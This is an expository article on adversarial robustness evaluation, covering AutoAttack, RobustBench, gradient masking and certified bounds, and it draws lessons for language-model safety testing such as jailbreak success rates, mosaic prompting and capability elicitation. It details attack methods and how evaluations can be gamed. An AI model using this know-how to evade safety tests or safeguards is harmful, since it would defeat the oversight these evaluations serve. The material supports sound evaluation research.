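# AutoAttack and RobustBench as a model for AI safety evaluation harnesses

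## Adversarial attacks, defenses and inflated robustness claims

AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks on image classifiers, with fixed settings so that anyone can run it the same way. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers mainly by how many test pictures they still classify correctly under AutoAttack. Both appeared in 2020 in the field of adversarial robustness, which studies how machine-learning models behave when someone picks inputs to make them fail. Researchers had been publishing defenses for years, and other researchers had broken most of them soon afterwards. Readers could no longer take robustness claims on trust, and running the same attacks on every system at least gave them a common minimum test. People who test large language models for safety now build shared tests for much the same reason.

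### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known illustration is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence, and changed its colour values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

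Goodfellow and colleagues chose the change using the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and its gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the answer worse. They moved each value one small step in the worse direction. They argued that such small steps are enough because their effects add up, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a well-chosen change of $\varepsilon$ in every input shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, and for a photograph $n$ can exceed a hundred thousand.

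A classifier's robustness can only be judged against a threat model, which states what attackers may change, what they know and what resources they have. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, attackers may usually change each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Researchers call this an $\ell_\infty$ bound with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031. A change this small should not alter the correct label, so any new label counts as the classifier's mistake. Real attackers are not bound by this limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledged this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defenses, but argued that a classifier that fails under the narrow limit will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Passing the narrow test does not show that a classifier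 would withstand realistic attacks.

The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can read the model's internals and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. In either case, Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers have long followed the same rule, called Kerckhoffs' principle, which lets a system's security depend on a secret key but not on a secret design.

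Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier still gets right under every change the threat model allows. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that it is NP-hard (no fast solution is known) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore attack the classifier and count the pictures it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. Trying changes at random is a poor substitute for an attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion.

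### Projected gradient descent

The most popular attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. It works like this:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
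3. Move every pixel value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit (the "projection").
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and check whether the label has changed.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $y$ the correct label, $\alpha$ the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ the projection back into it.

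Mądry and colleagues also turned PGD into a defense, called adversarial training. They attacked the network throughout its training and taught it the correct labels for the altered pictures. They then tested one such network on CIFAR-10 under attacks of different strengths, which could change each colour value by at most 8.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD pictures made on an undefended copy, then replayed | 86.0% |
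| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The rows differ only in the attack. A tester who stopped after one step would have published a robust accuracy about ten points too high, and one who only reused adversarial images made against the undefended copy would have found almost no weakness.

### Gradient masking

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the classifier's gradient to search for images that fool it. If a defense makes the gradient useless, PGD fails even though such images still exist within the perturbation limit. This is called gradient masking, and it accounts for a large part of the false robustness claims made before 2020.

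Thermometer encoding, a defense presented at ICLR 2018 (a leading machine-learning conference), replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker has no useful gradient to follow. The paper introduced a variant of PGD for these rows and reported 80% accuracy for a network trained against it, at the usual limit on pixel changes for CIFAR-10.

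Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reproduced the 80% and then changed the attack. They kept the real encoding when computing the network's answer but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The defenders had trained and tested the network against the same weak attack, and it had become good at withstanding that one. A system can overfit to a whole suite of attacks in the same way, doing well against those attacks without being equally robust to others. This can happen because someone tuned the system to the suite or because people kept the systems that happened to score well.

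The original results already suggested that the white-box attack was too weak. Adversarial images made on a different network cut the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without it can do, so the white-box attack should never be weaker. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as random sampling finding failures that PGD missed, or an attack with no limit on the size of the change not succeeding every time.

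### Nine defenses at one conference

Defensive distillation reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time. Athalye and colleagues later examined all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof. (One was a method of detecting altered inputs, which its developers did not regard as a defense.) Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from the defense's design. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially, testing each under the threat model its developers had chosen.

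PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean a picture before classifying it, fell from a claimed 46% accuracy under attack to 9%. Another defense resized and padded each picture at random. Its authors' strongest attack had left 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over random draws reduced accuracy to 0.0%. Defense-GAN was only partially broken, with the best working attack succeeding 45% of the time. The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training, and their authors had claimed less to begin with. One of them, the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

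In most of these breaks, the attackers read how the defense worked, found out why the usual attack failed on it and rebuilt the attack to address that. An attack that people design for one particular defense, using knowledge of that defense, is called an adaptive attack. A fixed attack runs unchanged on every target. An adapting attack is in between, a program that adjusts itself to the target's responses without anyone redesigning it.

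Carlini and colleagues put adaptive attacks at the centre of their guidelines. They argue that running even the best existing attacks with default settings is not sufficient, because other people tuned those attacks against older defenses. They also provide a long checklist but warn against relying on it, because its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some completely ineffective defenses would probably satisfy every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defenses of the time, does not satisfy them all.

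Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They observe that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could fail to evaluate their defenses properly, and attribute this to the lack of a procedure that works reliably without being tuned for each defense. The guidelines advise against relying on default settings, but Croce and Hein wanted a test that uses only default settings. They reduce this tension by proposing AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the ultimate attack.

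The guidelines also leave the testing largely to the people who built the defense. One working attack is enough to show that a defense fails, but its developers have to show that no attack works, and an attack may fail only because they ran it badly. Independent checks were scarce. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing defenses, there was only one that set out to re-evaluate earlier ones.

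### Two earlier shared tests

Researchers had tried before RobustBench to build a common test, which could spare authors from evaluating their own defenses. Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC at a security conference in 2019 as a uniform platform for comparing attacks and defenses. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objected mainly to DEEPSEC's use of averages. If a defense stops nine attacks completely and fails on every image against a tenth, its average score is 90%. Its robust accuracy is zero, because an attacker will use the tenth attack. A sound score counts an image as safe only if it survives every attack in the set. On CIFAR-10, a defense listed as NAT had the best average in DEEPSEC, although earlier attacks had shown it to be weaker than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. DEEPSEC also averaged across threat models, and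 the resulting number doesn't correspond to anything an attacker would do.

A more serious fault than the scoring was that DEEPSEC generated adversarial images on undefended models and tested the defended models on those same images, the procedure that left accuracy at 86.0% in the table above. Some of its code was also wrong. DEEPSEC's version of the one-step attack succeeded 30.4% of the time on a handwritten-digit model, while Carlini's version succeeded 66% of the time on the same model. Carlini examined four attacks and one defense in the platform and found at least one significant flaw in each. A broken attack does more harm in a shared platform than in a single paper, because it makes every defense tested with it look more robust than it is.

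RobustML was a website that collected authors' robustness claims alongside other people's attempts to refute them, and it ran no attacks of its own. This suits adaptive attacks well in principle, but Croce and colleagues report that the site relied entirely on community evaluations and received too few. That is unsurprising given the ten-to-one ratio of defense papers to re-evaluations. As a result, claims that nobody had attacked could appear beside claims that had survived serious attacks. RobustBench combines a standard test, AutoAttack, with an open invitation to submit adaptive attacks.

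### The same problem with language models

Tests of language models have counterparts for most of these terms. A jailbreak, the counterpart of an altered picture, is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse, though no rule like 8/255 limits what the attacker may write. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of target behaviors, on which an attack succeeds under a stated budget and grading rule. Pictures are easy to grade because each has a correct label, but text requires a judge, which is the model or rule that decides whether a response counts as harmful. Testing a model that can use tools also requires a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, runs it in a test environment, and records and scores what it does. In a third-party evaluation, a body that the developer does not own or govern tests the developer's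 model or practices. An embedded evaluator is such a body with continuing access inside the developer.

In 2018, Mądry and colleagues' work on adversarial training and a separate paper on thermometer encoding both reported defenses that had held up against the researchers' own attacks. Later attacks by other researchers broke thermometer encoding but did not overturn the claims for adversarial training. A developer who announces that a model has withstood a standard set of jailbreaks may be in either position, so it is unclear how much a pass on a shared test shows about the model's robustness.

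## Theory: what passing an attack test can prove

An attack test can prove that a classifier fails on a picture, but it cannot prove that the classifier withstands every allowed change to that picture. This follows from the definition of robust accuracy. Take $n$ test pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a classifier $f$ and the set $\Delta$ of changes that the threat model allows. Robust accuracy is then

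$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right].$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when the classifier gives the correct label and 0 otherwise, so a picture counts only if no allowed change produces a mistake. An attack tries only some of the changes in $\Delta$, so the accuracy under attack, $A$, can be too high but never too low.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change in $\Delta$ can make the classifier mislabel a particular picture. The share of pictures with a certificate, $C$, can be too low, because a picture may be robust without anyone having proved it, but it can never be too high. So

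$$C \le R \le A.$$

### How a certificate works

The simplest way to compute a certificate is interval bound propagation, which *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes and builds on. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take. If a pixel's value is 0.5 and attackers may change it by up to 0.3, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The method uses these ranges to compute the lowest and highest value each unit in the first layer can reach, then repeats this layer by layer up to the output scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the label cannot change.

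These ranges are usually wider than necessary because the method ignores how units depend on each other. For example, if two units always equal the same pixel, their difference is always zero, but for a pixel between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks to have tight verified bounds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on one of these networks, using the 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test set and allowing changes of up to 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy, and Croce and Hein cite a verified lower bound of 93.32%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so only 64 test digits remain in doubt. Someone may still invent a stronger attack, but under this threat model it cannot reduce accuracy on this test set below 93.32%. The robust accuracy originally reported for the network was 96.38%, so most of the uncertainty had come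 from weak attacks.

Certificates can also greatly underestimate robustness. Zhang and colleagues applied three verification methods to a small MNIST network trained with interval bounds, using the same perturbation limit of 0.3. All three methods gave valid lower bounds on the network's robust accuracy, but the results varied widely. Interval bounds proved 89.32% of the digits robust, while the other two methods, which are usually more precise, proved only 34.74% and 2.23%.

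### Why most classifiers have no useful certificate

Closing the gap between the bounds for every network would require computing robust accuracy exactly, which is NP-hard. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that verification is coNP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and a single output number. This holds for any region of inputs that has some volume, so choosing a convenient region does not help. The coNP-hardness explains why attackers have the easier task. One adversarial picture is a short proof of failure that anyone can check, but complexity theorists generally believe that for problems of this kind, some true claims of robustness have no comparably short proof.

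Even approximating the smallest successful change can be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) measures a change by its total size, summed over all input values. It proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always estimate the smallest successful change to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons.

These results are about the hardest cases, and the MNIST network shows that particular networks can be much easier. In practice, the easy ones are mostly networks trained to be certifiable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that verifiers cannot certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite steady improvements in the software. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026)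 measured what is given up to get a certificate. For each threat model, they adversarially trained a network, then used it as the teacher for a second network of the same design, trained to be certifiable.

| Test | Network | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, changes up to 0.3 | Adversarially trained | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, changes up to 0.3 | Trained to be certifiable | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
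| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | Adversarially trained | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | Trained to be certifiable | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The "about 0%" is an estimate from the first ten pictures in each case, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds. On MNIST, the certifiable network loses almost no accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it loses nearly 20 points on unaltered pictures and also does worse under AutoAttack than the adversarially trained network. But nobody can rule out an attack that lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy well below 41.99%.

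All scores on the RobustBench leaderboard are upper bounds on robustness. Croce and colleagues explain that the benchmark omits lower bounds because certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially in networks not trained for certification.

### Why there is no certificate for harm by language models

According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a general safety guarantee needs a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification. For image classifiers, the world model and specification are simple. The only possible events are pixel changes within the limit, and the specification is that the label must stay correct.

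Language models have no such specification. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, point out that "harmful behavior" has no natural definition over text, and that nobody has found a workable way to define which texts are close in meaning. Changing one word can reverse a request's meaning, and a request can be completely reworded without changing what it means. *LLM Censorship* (2023) describes a further difficulty called mosaic prompting, in which an attacker obtains several permissible answers and combines them into something impermissible, so a check on single answers would miss the harm. The paper also argues that whether an output's meaning is permissible can be undecidable, meaning no program could get every case right.

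Researchers have certified narrower properties. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) reports a defense whose certificates cover changes to 14.6 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. These certificates rule out attacks that alter a few words of a prompt, but an attacker can write a completely new prompt.

Kezins and colleagues studied guardrail classifiers, the filters that block harmful text going into or out of a model. They took 10,000 toxic texts, recorded how each filter represented them internally, and drew boxes around those representations. They then checked whether the filter's last layer would flag every point in the boxes. All three filters they had trained failed. But a point inside a box may not correspond to any text a person could write, and the researchers could not turn the unflagged points they found into prompts. The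 test therefore showed that these filters lack a guarantee, but not that an attacker could exploit the gaps.

### Combining several attacks

Without a certificate, testers can only tighten the upper bound, usually by running several attacks and counting only the pictures that survive them all. Suppose two attacks each leave 60 out of 100 pictures correctly classified:

| Pictures | Attack A | Attack B | Counts as robust |
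|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| 15 | succeeds | fails | no |
| 15 | fails | succeeds | no |
| 45 | fails | fails | yes |

DEEPSEC's averaging would give 60% here, but the classifier withstands both attacks on only 45% of the pictures. The combined score depends on how much the attacks overlap. It would be 60% if both attacks succeeded on the same 40 pictures, and 20% if they had no pictures in common. Adding an attack to a suite can never raise the score, and it can't push the score below the true robust accuracy, since every successful attack is a real failure of the classifier.

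A suite therefore benefits from attacks that work in different ways, although sometimes a single attack finds nearly all the failures. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks in AutoAttack separately on the MNIST network of Zhang and colleagues, and the network's accuracy under attack ranged from 93.97% to 96.84%. Together the attacks lowered it to 93.96%, so the three weaker ones fooled the network on just one test image that the strongest had missed.

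### Who moves last

A suite's designers choose its attacks before the next defense is built, while a real attacker can study the defense first. This difference can mislead a developer even when nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a developer has two candidate defenses. The first keeps 70% accuracy under every attack in the suite but only 10% under an attack the suite lacks. The second keeps 55% under all of these attacks, including the missing one. A developer who relies on the suite will pick the first, and an attacker who studies that defense will reduce its accuracy to 10%. The more candidates a developer compares on the suite, the more likely the winner is to have scored highest because of a gap in the suite.

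How easily a defense can exploit such a gap depends on what the test keeps fixed. AutoAttack fixes the procedure but computes new changes to the images from each classifier's gradients and outputs, so a developer cannot simply memorise the altered images. A fixed list of jailbreak prompts is much easier to exploit, because a developer can train a model to refuse those prompts and close variants of them. Kezins and colleagues write that red-teaming (testing in which people or programs play the attacker) establishes only "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible".

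Attacks can also overfit. Croce and colleagues observe that researchers usually tested new attacks on the same two well-known defenses, and that some attacks may have become specialised to them. Such an attack may do poorly against a defense that works differently. This is one reason RobustBench offers a large collection of models for testing attacks.

### What 300 clean prompts show

Random sampling supports a firmer conclusion than a collection of attacks, but about a different quantity. If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that it passes $n$ independently drawn prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean test at 95% confidence:

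$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 prompts, this is about 1%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives a slightly more cautious 1.2%.

The bound applies only to the distribution the tester drew the prompts from. For example, *Lumos* (2025) describes a "certification" that a model refuses harmful requests over three-turn conversations, based on 1,000 samples at 95% confidence. The conversations come from a hand-made set of seven questions about buying illegal drugs. A good result would be evidence only about conversations like these, not about conversations on other subjects or ones written by a skilled attacker.

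The bound also depends on the model's settings. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to a single prompt at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. They then developed a way to search for harmful answers and add up the model's exact probabilities of producing them. If the judge labels answers correctly, the total is a proven minimum for how often the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt, so this method also gives stronger proof of failure than of safety.

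A 1% failure rate also offers less protection when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 500$, it is 99.3%. A model can pass all 300 prompts in a test and still be almost certain to fail against an attacker who makes 500 attempts. Limiting that attacker's chance of success to 5% would require a failure rate of about 0.01%, and showing this at 95% confidence would take around 29,000 prompts without a failure.

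Both calculations assume independence, which is often wrong. If the 300 test prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and rewording makes little difference, the tester has closer to ten independent observations. The highest failure rate consistent with a clean test is then about 26%.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. A failure rate of 1% could mean that one request in a hundred always works and the others never do. Someone who picks one request and repeats it 500 times would then have a 1% chance of success, not the 99% the formula predicts. But attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they can adjust each attempt after a refusal and don't have to draw prompts at random.

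### Using the same test many times

Developers use a public benchmark's results to decide what to build next, so after enough rounds a high score may reflect the peculiarities of the test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with a simple attack on competition leaderboards. A competitor submits random guesses at hidden yes-or-no labels, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 10,000 labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combination should score about 57%, although the competitor has learned nothing that would help with new data.

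Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues (2015) proposed a related method in *The Reusable Holdout*. A program compares each result on the training data with the result on test data hidden from the analyst. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result. Otherwise it returns the hidden result with random noise added. Both methods limit how much people can learn about the test set from their scores.

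Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and improvements on the old test sets corresponded to larger improvements on the new ones. If developers had been overfitting, the later classifiers should have gained less on the new pictures. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final scores in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial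 overfitting.

This evidence is reassuring about the pictures in a robustness benchmark, but not about the attacks. Test pictures are roughly a random sample, so a classifier that does well on 10,000 of them will probably do well on others from the same source. Croce and Hein selected AutoAttack's four attacks rather than sampling them, and there is no population of attacks from which someone could draw four more to repeat the experiment of Recht and colleagues. Even if there were, a real attacker would look for the most damaging attack, not a typical one. The Ladder, which can keep people from learning a test set's hidden labels, would not help either, because AutoAttack's code is public and keeping it secret would not add the attacks it lacks.

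### Failing to find a dangerous ability

Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same limit. The tester wants to know whether a model could, for instance, break into a computer network, and failure is the reassuring result. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and testers do it with better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or additional training. The model's true ability is the best performance that any such method could produce. Testers try only some of these methods, so their best result is a lower bound on that ability.

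The zero-failure formula applies here with success in place of failure. If a model fails a task 20 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 14%. A user who can recognise a correct solution needs only one success and can make many more than 20 attempts.

A model may also fail at a task it is able to do. If it refuses because of its safety training, a jailbreak or further training may get it to comply. Testers can reduce this problem by training the model to attempt the task before they measure how well it does, and a failure after serious training is much better evidence of inability than a failure on the first prompt. But nobody has a general method for proving that a large model lacks an ability, so large models have no guarantee like the 93.32% one for the MNIST network. The case for safety has to rest on how thoroughly the testers tried, compared with what a determined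 user could do.

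## Controlled experiment: AutoAttack run on published defenses

Someone who tests a defense with PGD has to choose the loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts, and a bad choice makes the defense look stronger than it is. AutoAttack requires none of these choices. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 defense papers and compared the results with the robust accuracy each paper had reported.

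### Auto-PGD

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein developed because ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Running more steps does not make up for a badly chosen size. In their tests, the loss under ordinary PGD levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and those gave no better results.

Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. Each round takes an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point $z^{t+1}$, then combines this with the previous movement:

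$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha^t\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\right)$$

Here $\alpha^t$ is the current step size, and $\Pi$ again pulls the picture back within the limit. The last term, called momentum, carries over a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the attack while its steps are large.

The first step size is $2\varepsilon$, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Auto-PGD reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. With 100 steps, these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the reviews become more frequent towards the end. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

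1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The second condition deals with cycles, since an attack could keep meeting the 75% requirement while repeatedly raising the loss on three steps and losing the gain on the fourth. After halving the step size, Auto-PGD continues from the altered picture with the highest loss so far.

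Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It did worse mainly on networks with masked gradients, where very large steps worked best because they made PGD close to a random search. The average gain was small, with Auto-PGD reducing accuracy to 54.00% and the most reliable version of ordinary PGD reducing it to 54.84%.

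### The Difference of Logits Ratio loss

Changing the loss made a larger difference. PGD normally raises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The network computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, then $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

Suppose a network has four classes and gives a picture the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the correct class first. The correct class then has a probability $p_y$ of 86%, and the gradient gives the attack a direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 doesn't change any of its predictions, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the largest wrong-class probability for this picture falls to about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for the single-precision numbers that neural networks typically use. The computer rounds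 it to zero and rounds $p_y$ to 1. Every term in the cross-entropy gradient contains either $1-p_y$ or the probability of a wrong class, so the whole gradient becomes zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

The Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss avoids this by comparing the logits directly:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. The denominator is the gap between the highest logit, $z_{(1)}$, and the third highest, $z_{(3)}$. In the example, the loss is (3−5)/(5−1) = −0.5. Multiplying all logits by 100 gives (300−500)/(500−100), which is still −0.5. The loss rises towards zero as another class's logit approaches the correct one's, and it becomes positive when the predicted label changes.

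A network published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019 had this weakness. It classified 81.30% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%. Nearly all the entries in the gradient were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective, although this does not change any of the network's predictions. Across the 43 networks, switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%.

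AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which aims at one wrong class $t$ at a time:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The new denominator matters when the target class has the third-highest logit. With the old one, the loss in the example would be (1−5)/(5−1) = −1 and would stay there after any small change in the logits, so its gradient would be zero. The new one gives −4/4.5, or about −0.89, which changes with the logits. Targeting several classes in turn takes more computation than a single untargeted run, but it often finds failures that the untargeted attack misses. On a network by Zhang and Xu, the untargeted version reduced accuracy to 49.40% after five restarts, while the targeted version reduced it to 37.54%.

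### FAB and Square Attack

The other two attacks already existed. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas PGD looks for the most damaging change within a limit. In AutoAttack, FAB succeeds on a picture if the change it finds is within the limit.

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) outlines how FAB works. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and another class as if it were flat and estimates the nearest point on it. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 logits, and the absolute values of that lead's gradient add up to 100. Changing every input value by 2/100 = 0.02, which is within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.031, should then close the gap. Real boundaries are curved, so FAB repeats the estimate from each new point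 while staying close to the original image. Once the label changes, FAB moves part of the way back towards the original, in case a smaller change is enough.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of FAB to save computation. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class at every step, which is practical for ten classes but not for the thousand in ImageNet.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a black-box attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. The attack picks a random square in the picture, changes the colours there by as much as the limit allows and checks the network's new scores. It keeps the change if it brings the network closer to a mistake, meaning that it reduces the correct class's lead over its closest rival, $z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k$ (*On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, 2024). Otherwise,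 it discards the change and tries another square. The squares become smaller as the attack goes on.

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in a fixed order, and each attack gets only the pictures that have survived the earlier ones.

| Attack | Information used | Budget per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Gradients | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
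| Targeted FAB | Gradients | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Output scores only | 5,000 queries |

On CIFAR-10, the nine target classes include every wrong class. On datasets with more classes, they are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. Croce and Hein report that AutoAttack used a similar amount of computation to the defenses' original evaluations, on average, so its advantage did not come simply from more computation.

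### Results on 49 networks

Of the networks tested, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer to the same picture. Croce and Hein used the original networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained them with the original code. They kept each paper's limit on how much a picture could be changed, so in most cases the main difference was the attack.

For 48 of the 49 networks, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the network's paper had reported. The reduction was larger than 10 points for 13 networks and larger than 30 points for eight of those. The median reduction was 3.9 points. For example, a network by Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

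The one exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, who had reported 52.81% robust accuracy, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. They had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which took far more computation than AutoAttack. Defenders could therefore match AutoAttack if they tested hard enough.

The largest reductions included one of Wang and Zhang's networks, whose robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Pang and colleagues had replaced the cross-entropy loss in training and reported 31.4% for a network without adversarial training, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.00%. When they combined their method with adversarial training, they reported 55.0%. AutoAttack lowered this to 43.48%, so most of the reported robustness was real.

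These reductions also changed the ranking of the defenses. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at a limit of 8/255, the two highest published robust accuracies were 68.7% and 66.9%. Those networks ranked 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack. Seven of the 25 had higher published robust accuracy than the network of Mądry and colleagues but lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A researcher who used the published numbers to decide which idea to develop could easily have chosen one of these.

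Small differences deserve some caution because some papers had tested only a subset of the test images. The collection is also not a random sample of published defenses. Several authors did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not provide a network or code, and nobody knows how their defenses would have performed.

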